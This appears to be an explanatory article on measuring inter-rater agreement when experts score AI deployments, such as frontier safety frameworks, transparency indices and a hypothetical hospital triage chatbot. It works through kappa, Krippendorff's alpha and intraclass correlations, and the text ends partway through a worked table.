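# Do experts agree more when they score AI deployments against stated evidence?

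## What it means to score an AI deployment against stated evidence

Scoring an AI deployment means giving a number, a grade or a yes/no mark to an AI system that is in use or on offer, together with its setting, its safeguards and the organisation that runs it. The expert who gives the score often never uses the system and works from a file of policies, test results, incident logs or other material the operator has published or handed over. When a second expert scores the same file, anyone relying on the result will want to know whether the two scores match, and how much the match depends on the instructions that came with the file.

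The evidence in such files is rarely clear-cut. One example is *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a sheet on how AI companies report serious incidents, compiled by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. For Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the compilers wrote "No information found" under serious incident reporting frameworks. But they also listed a voluntary commitment to notify the US government when a model needs stronger protections than a stated level, and two 2025 reports on people misusing Claude. Without misreading the file, one expert could count the misuse reports as a kind of incident reporting, while another could refuse because past reports don't oblige the company to do anything next year.

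### Who asks for scores, and what hangs on them

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list several groups that could use scores for the safety policies AI companies publish. Regulators can check a policy against legal requirements, and investors can gauge their exposure. Firms that build on a company's model can see which risks they might inherit, and civil society groups can use the findings in their campaigns. California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish such policies and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. What counts as a violation remains legally unclear, so someone will have to read a document and decide whether a violation occurred.

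Buyers also want scores. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes a panel of technologists, architects, developers, subject experts and business staff who rated platforms for AI agents, which are software that carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself. The panel gave marks from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. The organisers averaged the marks for each dimension and added up the averages, giving each platform a total between 9 and 90. They did not keep the individual raters' marks, so nobody can now work out whether the panel agreed. A middling total could mean that most raters gave middling marks, or that some gave high marks and others gave low ones.

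A hospital choosing a chatbot is in much the same position, except that a wrong choice may affect patients. The higher the stakes, the more agreement one would want before acting on a score. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) therefore proposes a higher minimum level of agreement for scores used to decide on deployment, assess legal compliance or report to regulators than for safety and risk scores in general.

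### From free opinion to evidence rule

A *rubric* is the full set of criteria, scales and descriptions that raters apply. An *anchor* is a written description of what a score on a scale means. An *evidence expectation* is a stated rule about which documents, tests or facts must be present before a rater may give a score. *Anchored scoring* gives every level an anchor and, in its strict form, an evidence expectation too. *Unaided judgement* is an expert's rating made without anchors or evidence expectations.

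Scoring methods range from loose to strict. In the loosest, the expert writes a free overall opinion. A numbered scale without descriptions is stricter because it fixes the form of the answer, but each rater still decides what the numbers mean. A scale with described levels is stricter again, and the strictest method is a yes/no indicator with a stated rule for evidence.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, use a scale with seven described levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. At 50%, a company has "moderately addressed" the criterion, and the rater should see "partial implementation with a structured approach, though important gaps remain". At 75%, only minor gaps remain. Raters also have a checklist of elements for each criterion, so they don't rely on adjectives alone. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric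 for AI Safety Frameworks*, similarly describe grades from A to F. A C leaves "notable areas for improvement" and a D leaves "major areas for improvement". They warned that graders might find the six tiers hard to tell apart.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the clearest example of strict scoring against stated evidence. It scores AI developers each year on how much they disclose, using 100 yes/no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each indicator a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. The full wording appears in the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The definition of the indicator on security incidents is "Are major security incidents involving the model disclosed?"

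With that question alone, raters could disagree about whether a developer must disclose all incidents or only some, and to whom. The notes remove most of this ambiguity. Scorers award the point if the developer states how to submit a report, how quickly it will respond, and when and whether it discloses results, even if it doesn't publish every incident. The evidence rule therefore also changes what is scored somewhat, from disclosing incidents to having a policy about disclosing them.

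Asking raters to *show* evidence is a weaker demand than telling them which evidence suffices, and the two are easy to confuse. An early maturity model for AI governance illustrates the weaker demand. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, built it on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary set of practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their questionnaire has 60 statements under nine topics, and evaluators score those that apply from 1 to 5. To reach a score, the evaluator judges three things as low, medium or high:

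- how much of NIST's recommended activity the organisation covers;
- how robust the activity is, which includes whether it is regular, systematic and properly resourced;
- how diverse the people are whose input it draws on.

Each score is based on a sum of ratings, where low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. A total of 3 gives a score of 1, totals of 4 or 5 give 2, totals of 6 or 7 give 3, a total of 8 gives 4, and a total of 9 gives 5.

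Evaluators must then "provide the evidence and rationale for the scoring". They largely decide for themselves what counts as evidence, which may be a company document or their own experience inside the company. In a worked example, Dotan and colleagues rated a Duolingo document "high" on coverage although it left out environmental impacts and third-party issues such as copyright. Another careful reader could have rated it "medium". Dotan and colleagues predicted "vast variations in evaluator behaviors" under the guidelines as they stood.

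Later rubrics contain rules of the stronger sort, though often for things other than deployments. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) scores assurance frameworks, and a framework gets no credit for telling organisations to keep a risk register unless it supplies the template or schema for one. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) scores benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, with anchors frozen before the pilot. On one dimension, a benchmark could get a 2 only if it explicitly tested behaviour such as repairing a misunderstanding; testing whether a model remembers what the user said was not enough. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) does score deployments, and it defines their levels by the evidence a deployment can produce, on demand, about a specific decision.

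### A triage chatbot under each form

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them to come to the emergency department, see a family doctor or stay at home. An emergency physician and a security engineer must score its incident monitoring. Their file contains a short policy, an error log and the minutes of one review meeting between nurses and IT staff. Under the policy, staff must report "serious" chatbot errors through a web form and are promised a "prompt" reply. The log has fourteen entries from the past six months, each with a note of what staff did about the error. Nothing in the file covers telling patients or the public about errors.

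Suppose the hospital wants only an overall opinion. The physician writes that monitoring is sound because somebody logs the errors and acts on them. The engineer writes that the hospital has made a decent start but has set no deadlines. It is hard to tell whether they disagree.

On a bare scale from 1 to 10, the physician gives a 7 and the engineer a 4. The scores alone don't show why they differ. The engineer may consistently score lower than other raters, which researchers call rater severity, or the physician may have overlooked the missing deadlines.

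SaferAI's level descriptions are actually used to score company policies. If the physician and the engineer applied them to the chatbot, the physician might choose 75% and the engineer 50%. They would then disagree only about whether a missing deadline is a minor gap or an important one. This is an improvement, because they can argue about the chatbot instead of about what a 7 means. The descriptions don't settle the argument, though, and Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary between neighbouring levels "is not always sharp".

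The NIST-based model has a statement that fits the case closely: "We monitor incidents related to this system and responses to them post-deployment." The physician judges coverage high, robustness medium and diversity of input low, which gives 6 points and a score of 3. The engineer judges coverage medium and the other two low, which gives 4 points and a score of 2. Their scores still differ, but both had to write down their reasons, so a third person can see that the engineer did not accept one meeting in six months as a regular practice.

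In the final version of the example, the hospital adopts the Transparency Index's rule for incident reporting, which has three conditions. The web form meets the condition on how to submit a report. It is doubtful that "prompt" states how quickly the hospital will respond. The file contains nothing on when or whether the hospital discloses results. Since all three conditions must hold, both raters give a 0 without having to resolve their disagreement over "prompt". The drawback is that the log and the minutes, which accounted for most of the file and most of the disagreement, no longer affect the score.

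A yes/no rule still leaves room for judgement. Scorers for the Index gave IBM the point on misuse incidents for a policy under which the team "endeavors" to respond within 48 hours "or as soon as possible", and disclosure "may be made". A stricter scorer might have withheld the point. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) states that a detailed rubric reduces unstructured judgement but cannot eliminate interpretation.

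Raters need a rule for missing evidence. If the file doesn't mention telling patients about errors, the hospital may have no such practice, or it may have one and have left the document out. Dotan and colleagues ask evaluators to record whether evidence is lacking or points the other way. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* allows a "not-scorable" entry where the evidence supports neither conclusion. Without such a rule, one rater may count the gap against the hospital while the other gives it the benefit of the doubt, and they will disagree even though they read the same pages.

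### Agreement, stability and validity

People often call a scoring system "reliable" or "objective" without saying whether they mean that different raters give the same score, that the same thing would get the same score later or from another panel, or that the score is right.

*Agreement* concerns the first question. The physician and the engineer agree when both give a 0, and researchers have coefficients that correct for matches expected by chance. Agreement is not always what a rubric's designers want most. Dotan and colleagues call the subjectivity of their scores "a feature, not a bug", because they aim to convey reasoned judgements that help a company improve. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), the experts' disagreements were not random and followed differences in clinical outlook. A hospital might well learn more from knowing that its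 physician and engineer have different concerns than from a single number. But if the hospital must decide whether to keep the chatbot, and scores of 7 and 4 are supposed to measure the same quality, at least one of those scores is wrong.

*Stability* means that the same raters give an unchanged deployment the same score at a later date. Suppose the hospital changes nothing for a year and the same two raters score its chatbot again. The physician, who has since seen several worse chatbots, now gives it an 8 on the bare scale. A fixed evidence rule offers some protection against that kind of drift, but only while the rule stays the same. Wan and colleagues carried only 9 of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators unchanged into the 2025 edition, partly because some old indicators rewarded useless disclosures, such as the statement that a language model is capable of "text generation". As a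 result, a developer that repeated its earlier answers word for word could lose points. For this reason, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* recommends keeping every version of a rubric and recording the raters' initial scores beside the final consensus.

*Validity*, which concerns the third question, is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. Two raters can agree perfectly on a score that misleads its readers. In the Transparency Index, for example, a developer earns the point on bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws, either by describing its programme or by disclosing that it has none. This is defensible as a measure of transparency, but anyone who took the point as a sign of safety would be mistaken, however well the scorers agreed. The Index's incident indicators contain no such exception, but if the hospital wrote one into its own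 rule, a chatbot with no monitoring could earn the same mark as one with excellent monitoring, as long as the hospital disclosed that it had none.

A related weakness affects any rubric that scores documents. Stelling and colleagues point out that their criteria can show whether a company has committed to a process but not whether the process is any good; a company could promise outside audits and then pick auditors without the expertise. The hospital's fourteen log entries are similarly ambiguous. They may mean that the chatbot errs often, or that staff are unusually diligent about recording errors. What gets logged also depends largely on what the policy means by "serious". If the chatbot sends home a patient who returns by ambulance and recovers, one ward may log the case and another may not. *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026), from the Frontier Model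 Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says that the design of any regime for reporting to governments depends on how it defines the events that trigger a report.

To find out whether a high score for incident monitoring means anything, we would have to compare scores with later outcomes, such as how quickly hospitals caught and corrected bad advice. Rubric designers have not always done this. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, sensibly reports an agent's rating separately from the strength of the evidence behind it. But it sets every parameter that decides a level by judgement or as an engineering choice, and calibrates none of them against outcomes.

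## How agreement between raters is measured

Researchers need to know how much scores depend on who gave them before they can compare the scores with later outcomes. They measure this with a few related coefficients, which differ in what they count as disagreement. For the same set of ratings, one coefficient can be 0.44 and another 0.89. A claim that one rubric produces more agreement than another therefore means little unless the reader knows which coefficient was used.

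### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same score. With more than two raters, researchers usually report the share of rater pairs that match. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten AI developers on 100 yes/no indicators, and its raters agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores.

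The trouble with this figure is that some matches would occur even if the raters paid no attention to the developers. Suppose one rater gives the point on 40% of items and the other on 30%, both at random. They will both give it on 12% of items and both withhold it on 42%, so they agree 54% of the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to take such matches out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

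A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. For the Transparency Index, kappa was 0.67 and observed agreement was 85.2%. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives (0.852 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 55%. The raters therefore agreed about 30 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 45.

Chance agreement would be 55% if both raters gave the point on roughly 34% of items, which is consistent with the published average developer score of 37 out of 100. If the developers had been far more open and both raters had given the point on 90% of items, chance agreement would have been 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and the same 85.2% agreement would have yielded a kappa of only 0.18.

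| Out of 1,000 scores | Each rater gives the point on 34% | Each rater gives the point on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the point | 266 | 826 |
| Both withhold it | 586 | 26 |
| They differ | 148 | 148 |
| Percent agreement | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Chance agreement | 55% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The low kappa is still informative, although it is partly fair to object that experts don't award points at random, so the chance figure describes something that never happens. In the right-hand column, each rater withheld 100 points, but only 26 of those were the same ones. A regulator who wanted a list of failings would get a largely different list from each rater, despite the 85.2% agreement.

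Plain kappa counts every mismatch the same, which is a drawback on scales with more than two levels. A 7 against a 6 counts as much as a 7 against a 1. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more raters. It calculates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled scores and requires the same number of ratings for every item. William Caban, in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends reporting Fleiss' kappa beside an ordinal coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha. If kappa is clearly lower, the raters are probably often just one level apart, which is a much milder problem than raters at opposite ends of the scale.

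### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha, which comes from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two scores for the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two scores in the whole set, whichever items they belong to. For categories, the difference is 0 or 1. For numerical scores, it is the squared distance between them, and for ordered levels researchers use a distance based on ranks. Alpha works for any number of raters, even when some of them have skipped some items.

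Suppose the hospital from the previous section now runs three chatbots. The physician scores them 7, 8 and 9, and the engineer scores them 4, 5 and 6. The two are always 3 points apart, so the observed disagreement is 3², or 9. The squared distance averages 7 across all possible pairs of the six scores, so alpha is 1 − 9/7, or −0.29. It is negative because two scores for the same chatbot are further apart, on average, than two scores picked at random.

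But the physician and the engineer rank the three chatbots identically and differ only in how severely they score. Whether −0.29 is a fair description depends on how the hospital wants to use the scores. If it keeps every chatbot that scores above 6, the physician would keep all three and the engineer none. If it only wants to know which one is best, they agree completely.

### The intraclass correlation coefficient

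The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, makes this choice explicit. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. The rest of the variation has two parts: rater *severity* and a *remainder*, which includes a rater's special fondness for one item or an off day. For a single rater there are two versions:

ICC for consistency = items / (items + remainder)

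ICC for absolute agreement = items / (items + severity + remainder)

Each word in the formulas stands for a variance, the average squared distance from a mean. In the chatbot example, the variance is 1 for items, 4.5 for severity and 0 for the remainder. The ICC for consistency is a perfect 1.00, and the ICC for absolute agreement is 1/5.5, or 0.18.

This difference matters when comparing anchored with unaided scoring, because one of the main effects an anchor could have is to bring harsh and lenient raters to the same level. An ICC for consistency excludes differences in severity, so it would not show that improvement.

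The second choice is between the reliability of one rater and that of a panel's average. When a panel of *k* raters averages its scores, severity and remainder are both divided by *k*, but the differences between items don't change. Averaging the physician's and the engineer's scores raises absolute agreement from 0.18 to 1/(1 + 2.25), or 0.31. The two choices give four common ICCs, usually written ICC(A,1), ICC(C,1), ICC(A,k) and ICC(C,k), where A stands for absolute agreement and C for consistency. Many papers use an older notation in which ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) are the two consistency versions.

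### What a larger panel buys

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of a panel's average from that of a single rater, *r*:

panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The study in which psychiatrists rated AI answers about mental health had a single-rater ICC of 0.269. With three raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average score a reliability of 0.807 / 1.538, or 0.525. Solving for *k*, the number of raters needed to reach 0.80, gives 0.80 × (1 − 0.269) / (0.269 × (1 − 0.80)) = 10.9, or about 11 raters. Adding more raters after that helps little, and a panel of 20 would reach only 0.88.

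A larger panel produces a better average score because one expert's errors partly cancel out another's. But its members don't agree with each other more, so eleven psychiatrists would disagree as much as three do.

The formula assumes that the added raters are as good as the first ones and that their errors are independent, because shared errors don't cancel when scores are averaged. Suppose we measured the 0.269 among psychiatrists from many clinics but recruited the panel from a single clinic, where a third of each rater's error is a habit that all of them share. A panel of 11 would then have a reliability of 0.48 instead of 0.80, and no panel from that clinic, however large, could exceed 0.52.

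The same problem arises when AI models are the raters. Caban warns that a panel of models from one provider will show inflated agreement, and recommends using models from at least two providers. A high coefficient from a single-provider panel is misleading because the models' shared error makes them look reliable.

### A panel average that hides weak individual agreement

In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that searches data from fitness trackers and phones for possible signs of disease. Fifteen experts reviewed manuscripts written by this system and competing systems, scoring each from 1 to 5 on seven qualities such as soundness and novelty. For the 21 sessions in which a reviewer scored the same three systems, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.443, which is too low even for tentative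 conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. ICC(3,k) was 0.888, which Kim and colleagues called "excellent".

They attribute the gap to reviewers using the scale differently while agreeing on which systems were better. This probably explains part of it. Pairs of reviewers ordered the manuscripts similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.65, though a pair typically had only four manuscripts in common. But alpha here describes individual reviewers' scores, while ICC(3,k) describes a panel's average score, so the two would differ even if every reviewer used the scale the same way.

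A second panel in the same work lets us separate the two causes. Twelve physicians and physicians-in-training each rated 17 possible disease signs on seven questions, and Kim and colleagues published the single-rater ICC as well. Three of the seven questions are enough to show the pattern:

| Question | Alpha | ICC(3,1), one clinician | ICC(3,k), average of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| How feasible is it to measure? | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
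| Is the association genuine? | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Would you act on it for a patient? | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

Moving from alpha to ICC(3,1) removes differences in severity but barely changes the figure, though the comparison is approximate because this alpha uses ranks and the ICC uses the numbers themselves. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from moving from one clinician to twelve. With 0.36 and twelve raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.87, which matches the published value. So for this panel, the fact that clinicians "differed in their absolute use of the scale" explains only a small part of the gap.

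Kim and colleagues analyse the panel's mean rating rather than individual ratings, so 0.87 is the right figure for their purpose. A hospital that plans to ask a single clinician would need the single-rater figure instead. That figure is also usually the relevant one for published scores of AI deployments, which often rest on one or two raters.

### A coefficient that falls because the items are alike

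An ICC also depends on how much the items differ, which has nothing to do with the raters. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four physics instructors scored ten handwritten exam answers on six skills, each from 0 to 3. The instructors practised together first, then scored alone. Their ICC was 0.88 for all ten answers, 0.92 for the seven that were clearly good or clearly bad, and 0.28 for the three middling ones.

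Tang and colleagues conclude that partly correct answers are hard to score consistently. They published every instructor's total for every script, so readers can check how much of the drop this explains. The instructors disagreed somewhat more about the middling scripts, where their totals for one script typically varied by 2.1 points, against 1.7 for the clear ones. But the three middling scripts were also much closer together, with average totals from 11.5 to 14.25, compared with 4.75 to 18 across the whole set.

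The ICC fell from 0.88 for all ten scripts to 0.28 for the three middling ones mostly because those three were so similar to each other. If the instructors had disagreed about them only as much as they did about the clear ones, the ICC for the three would still have been just 0.37. If they had disagreed about all ten as much as they did about the middling ones, the ICC for all ten would have been 0.84. Three scripts are also far too few for a precise estimate.

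These three scripts show, too, how much hangs on the version of the ICC. Tang and colleagues describe theirs as the reliability of the raters' average score, but their published figures match the single-rater version for absolute agreement. From the same twelve totals one can calculate all four:

| | One instructor | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Consistency | 0.54 | 0.82 |

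In a second round, the same instructors scored ten other scripts with a new rubric, a checklist that awarded points for specific steps. The overall ICC rose to 0.94, and the ICC for middling scripts rose from 0.28 to 0.89. The checklist may not account for all of that increase, because the scripts were different, the instructors had more practice, and an ICC can rise just because the new scripts differ more from one another.

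The spread between instructors is a better measure of agreement here than the ICC, because it doesn't depend on how much the scripts differ from each other. It fell from about 1.8 points per script to 1.4, while the scale grew from 18 points to 20. The improvement is modest, and some of it comes from three perfect answers that everyone gave full marks. A fair test of a rubric would have comparable raters score the same items with and without it.

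### A coefficient near zero when almost every rating is high

Items look most alike when nearly all of them get a high score. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, tested TERE4AI, a tool that reads a system's documentation and writes out what the EU's AI Act requires of that system. Five experts in AI ethics rated 37 of these requirements for correctness, completeness and clarity on a scale from 1 to 5, with every level described in words. They also said whether each requirement was specific to the system. Alpha was −0.13 for correctness, −0.12 for completeness, 0.16 for clarity and 0.15 for specificity.

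Of the 184 correctness ratings, 175 were a 4 or a 5. If we count 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", 91% of expert pairs agreed. The earlier figures therefore don't by themselves show that the experts were at odds or that the described levels had failed.

But the 91% is not evidence of careful agreement either, because when 95% of all ratings are high, two ratings picked at random will fall on the same side about 91% of the time. Similarly, the study's AI judge agreed with the experts' majority on the correctness of all 37 requirements, but a judge that called everything correct without reading it would have done the same.

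Differences in the experts' severity pushed alpha below zero, as they did with the hospital's chatbots. One expert gave every requirement a 5 for correctness, while two others mostly gave 4s. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues rightly conclude that each expert thought highly of the tool's output, but that the ratings give no evidence that the experts would rank the requirements alike. The ratings are also little help in judging whether the described levels helped, because that would require a sample with some bad requirements.

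High agreement of this kind can also depend on which experts are counted. A sixth expert rated 17 requirements and scored nine of them below 4 on clarity, while each of the other five scored at most one of the same 17 that low. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues disclose that they decided to report this expert separately after the ratings came in. Including the ratings would have changed alpha by no more than 0.03 and would not have changed any majority. Still, readers told only that experts "almost always agreed" on clarity would not know that one of the six found about half of the 17 requirements unclear.

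### Where the cut-offs come from

Most papers describe their coefficient with a word such as "substantial" or "excellent", taken from one of a few published scales. The biostatisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the best-known scale, for kappa, in 1977 while discussing two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. They called its divisions "clearly arbitrary". The psychologist Domenic Cicchetti offered another in 1994 as a rule of thumb for psychological tests. Terry Koo and Mae Li published a stricter one for the ICC in a chiropractic journal in 2016. Krippendorff set two limits for alpha for use in content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories.

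| Scale | Coefficient | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | 0 to 0.20 slight, to 0.40 fair, to 0.60 moderate, to 0.80 substantial, above that almost perfect |
| Cicchetti | Kappa and ICC | below 0.40 poor, to 0.59 fair, to 0.74 good, from 0.75 excellent |
| Koo and Li | ICC | below 0.50 poor, to 0.75 moderate, to 0.90 good, above that excellent |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | below 0.667 too low, to 0.80 tentative conclusions only, from 0.80 reliable |

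The boundaries on these scales are conventions, not mathematical results, and different scales can give similar values different labels. Kim and colleagues, using a threshold of 0.75, called an ICC of 0.888 excellent, while Tang and colleagues, following Koo and Li, called 0.88 good. The choice of coefficient matters more than the choice of scale. On Koo and Li's scale, the physics instructors' agreement on the three middling scripts is poor, moderate or good, depending on which of the four ICCs is used.

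Small samples also make estimates of agreement imprecise. For the question of whether clinicians would act on a finding, Kim and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for alpha of 0.13 to 0.49, which spans slight to moderate agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

Researchers can also change what counts as agreement but keep the standard labels for kappa values. In *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), a set of tests for AI models that give health advice at home, five raters ranked six AI answers from best to worst. Two raters counted as agreeing on an answer if their ranks for it were no more than one place apart. Random rankings would meet this standard 44% of the time and match exactly 17% of the time. Most of the resulting kappas fell between 0.61 and 0.80, which the paper calls "substantial" agreement, citing Landis and Koch. This may well be a sensible measure for rankings, but "substantial"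 here means that the raters were usually close, which is a weaker claim than most readers would assume.

Caban calls it a "category error" to use Landis and Koch's scale as a pass mark for AI judges. Caban's own minimum alpha rises with the stakes, from 0.67 for exploratory work to 0.70 for scores of safety, bias or risk and 0.80 for scores used to decide on deployment or legal compliance. These minimums are also conventions. Caban suggests a minimum ICC of 0.70 for the match between simulated and real users, and describes it as a "round-number convention" set just above Krippendorff's limit.

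Converting the ICC into points on the scale is more useful, at least for numerical scores. The typical error of one score is the standard deviation of all the scores multiplied by the square root of (1 − ICC). If company ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error is about 4.5 points with an ICC of 0.80 and 5.7 points with an ICC of 0.67. A gap of 4 points between two companies therefore means little in either case, even though an ICC of 0.80 meets the "reliable" standard and 0.67 barely counts as tentative.

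### How often researchers report any of this

For his survey in *Measurement Without Validity*, released in August 2026, Caban read 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on the evaluation of AI agents. His main finding was that 26 of them, or 47%, reported neither percent agreement between raters nor a chance-corrected statistic. Another five reported only percent agreement, so 31 in total did not correct for chance. Eleven used a coefficient that didn't suit their design, such as plain kappa on an ordered scale. Two chose a suitable coefficient but gave no standard for judging it, and Caban found no fault with the remaining 11.

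These shares don't tell us how common the practice is in the field. Caban picked the papers to cover nine categories, some of them made up of papers with known failings, so the sample was bound to contain many such papers. Five of the 55 had no ratings of their own to report on. Several others, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench, grade an agent's work with automatic tests. They have no second rater, and Caban says elsewhere that reliability is undefined for them, so it seems harsh to count them as having left something out.

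Caban classified all the papers in the survey alone, then had three AI models from different developers do the same, five times each. Alpha among the four raters was 0.834 for the simple question of which coefficient a paper reported, but only 0.536 for whether that coefficient was suitable, well below Caban's own minimum for exploratory work. Caban found some failing in 80% of the papers, but the four raters' figures ranged from 61% to 84%. Caban rightly bases the survey's argument on the count of 26.

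No second human took part, so the 0.834 shows that one person and three models can find the same fact in a paper. The models had to quote the sentence supporting each answer, and 8 to 10% of their quotations did not appear in the paper.

The raters, papers and instructions were the same for both questions. Agreement was high (0.834) when the answer was printed in the document and much lower (0.536) when raters had to judge whether a method was good enough. This weakly suggests that experts agree more when they score against stated evidence. But the two questions also differ in difficulty, and an evidence rule that raises agreement may do so by replacing a hard question with an easier one.

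## Why stated anchors might raise agreement, and why sceptics doubt it

An anchor or an evidence rule can raise agreement only by removing something that makes raters differ. Raters differ for more than one reason, and a rule that addresses one may not affect the others. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for tests in the 1960s and early 1970s, separates these reasons. So does the account of "noise" in professional judgement that Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave in their 2021 book *Noise*.

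### Four sources of variation

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat judgement as a kind of measurement, with the human mind as the instrument. Its errors have two components, which *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), an application of the book to radiation oncology, defines briefly. Bias is the average error. Noise is unwanted variability among judgements that should be identical. A panel whose members all score every chatbot exactly two points too high has bias but no noise. Noise divides further:

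system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise is another term for rater severity. Stable pattern noise is a rater's lasting personal response to particular kinds of case, and occasion noise is the change in a rater's scores when they see the same case again while tired or rushed. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) link the second equation to an older technique that uses regression to predict a judge's ratings from the cues in each case. The predictable part reflects how that judge weighs the cues, and the rest counts as occasion noise.

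Generalizability theory makes nearly the same division but also includes the real differences that raters are trying to measure. In simplified form, the variance of a set of scores is the sum of four parts:

| Part | Name in *Noise* | Example | What should reduce it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real differences between deployments | None | One chatbot has better monitoring than another | Nothing |
| Rater severity | Level noise | The engineer scores every chatbot lower than the physician does | Anchors |
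| Rater-by-deployment differences | Stable pattern noise | The physician favours chatbots with full logs, the engineer those with firm deadlines | Evidence expectations |
| One-off error | Occasion noise | The engineer reads one file late at night and misses a page | Splitting the judgement into items |

Telling the last two parts apart requires the same raters to score the same files twice, with enough time in between to forget their first scores. Any difference between a rater's two scores for the same file is then one-off error. With only one round of scoring, the ICC formulas combine the two parts in the remainder.

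The Los Angeles Review of Books reviewer of *Noise* was convinced by its claim that pattern noise is usually much larger than level noise. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a typical performance rating at work relates to the person's performance, and that the rest is noise of all three kinds. That would correspond to a single-rater ICC of about 0.25.

Experts who share a scale can still disagree widely. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, studied a Polish exam in which 232 candidates for judgeships had 390 minutes to sentence the same defendant from the same file of over 100 pages. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a PhD student, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% an unsuspended prison term and 5% a fine. The law gave every candidate the same sentencing ranges, and Uhl and Pickett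 conclude that such ranges leave judges room to treat identical defendants differently. Since each candidate sentenced only one defendant, the study can't show how much of the spread came from some candidates being harsher in general and how much from different readings of the case.

### What each device should change

Anchors should mostly reduce severity, because harsh and lenient raters then match each chatbot to the same descriptions.

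Evidence expectations should mostly reduce rater-by-deployment differences. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarises older research on judgement, which found that even people with considerable experience of a task weigh the same cues very differently. One rater might treat a full error log as the best sign of good monitoring, while another looks for deadlines. Anchors alone do little to reduce such differences, because each rater can sincerely believe that the chatbot fits the description for 75%. A rule that names the documents required for 75% does more, because it settles which evidence counts. It should also prevent some one-off errors, because a rater who has to point to a document is less likely to overlook it.

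Splitting a judgement into items should reduce one-off error. The same summary reports that judgements become less consistent as the number of cues grows, so a rater should make fewer errors on a narrow question, which involves fewer cues, than on a broad one. Averaging the items also partly cancels the errors. With ten equally weighted items and independent errors, the variance of the error in the average is a tenth of that on one item. But if half of the variance on each item is common to all ten, perhaps because the rater was in a bad mood, the figure is 55%. Splitting can also reduce rater-by-deployment differences if a fixed formula combines the items, so that raters can't apply their own weights.

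### A worked example

Suppose many raters score many hospital chatbots on a scale from 1 to 10 with no stated anchors. In this invented example, real differences between the chatbots have a variance of 1.0, differences in raters' overall severity 0.5, raters' disagreements about particular chatbots 0.8, and one-off error 0.7. The single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement is then 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.7), or 0.33, which isn't unusually low.

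The hospitals then add anchors, which cut severity to 0.1. Later they add evidence rules, which halve the rater-by-deployment part:

| | Severity | Rater-by-deployment | One-off error | Single-rater ICC | Raters needed for a panel ICC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare scale | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 8 |
| With anchors | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.38 | 7 |
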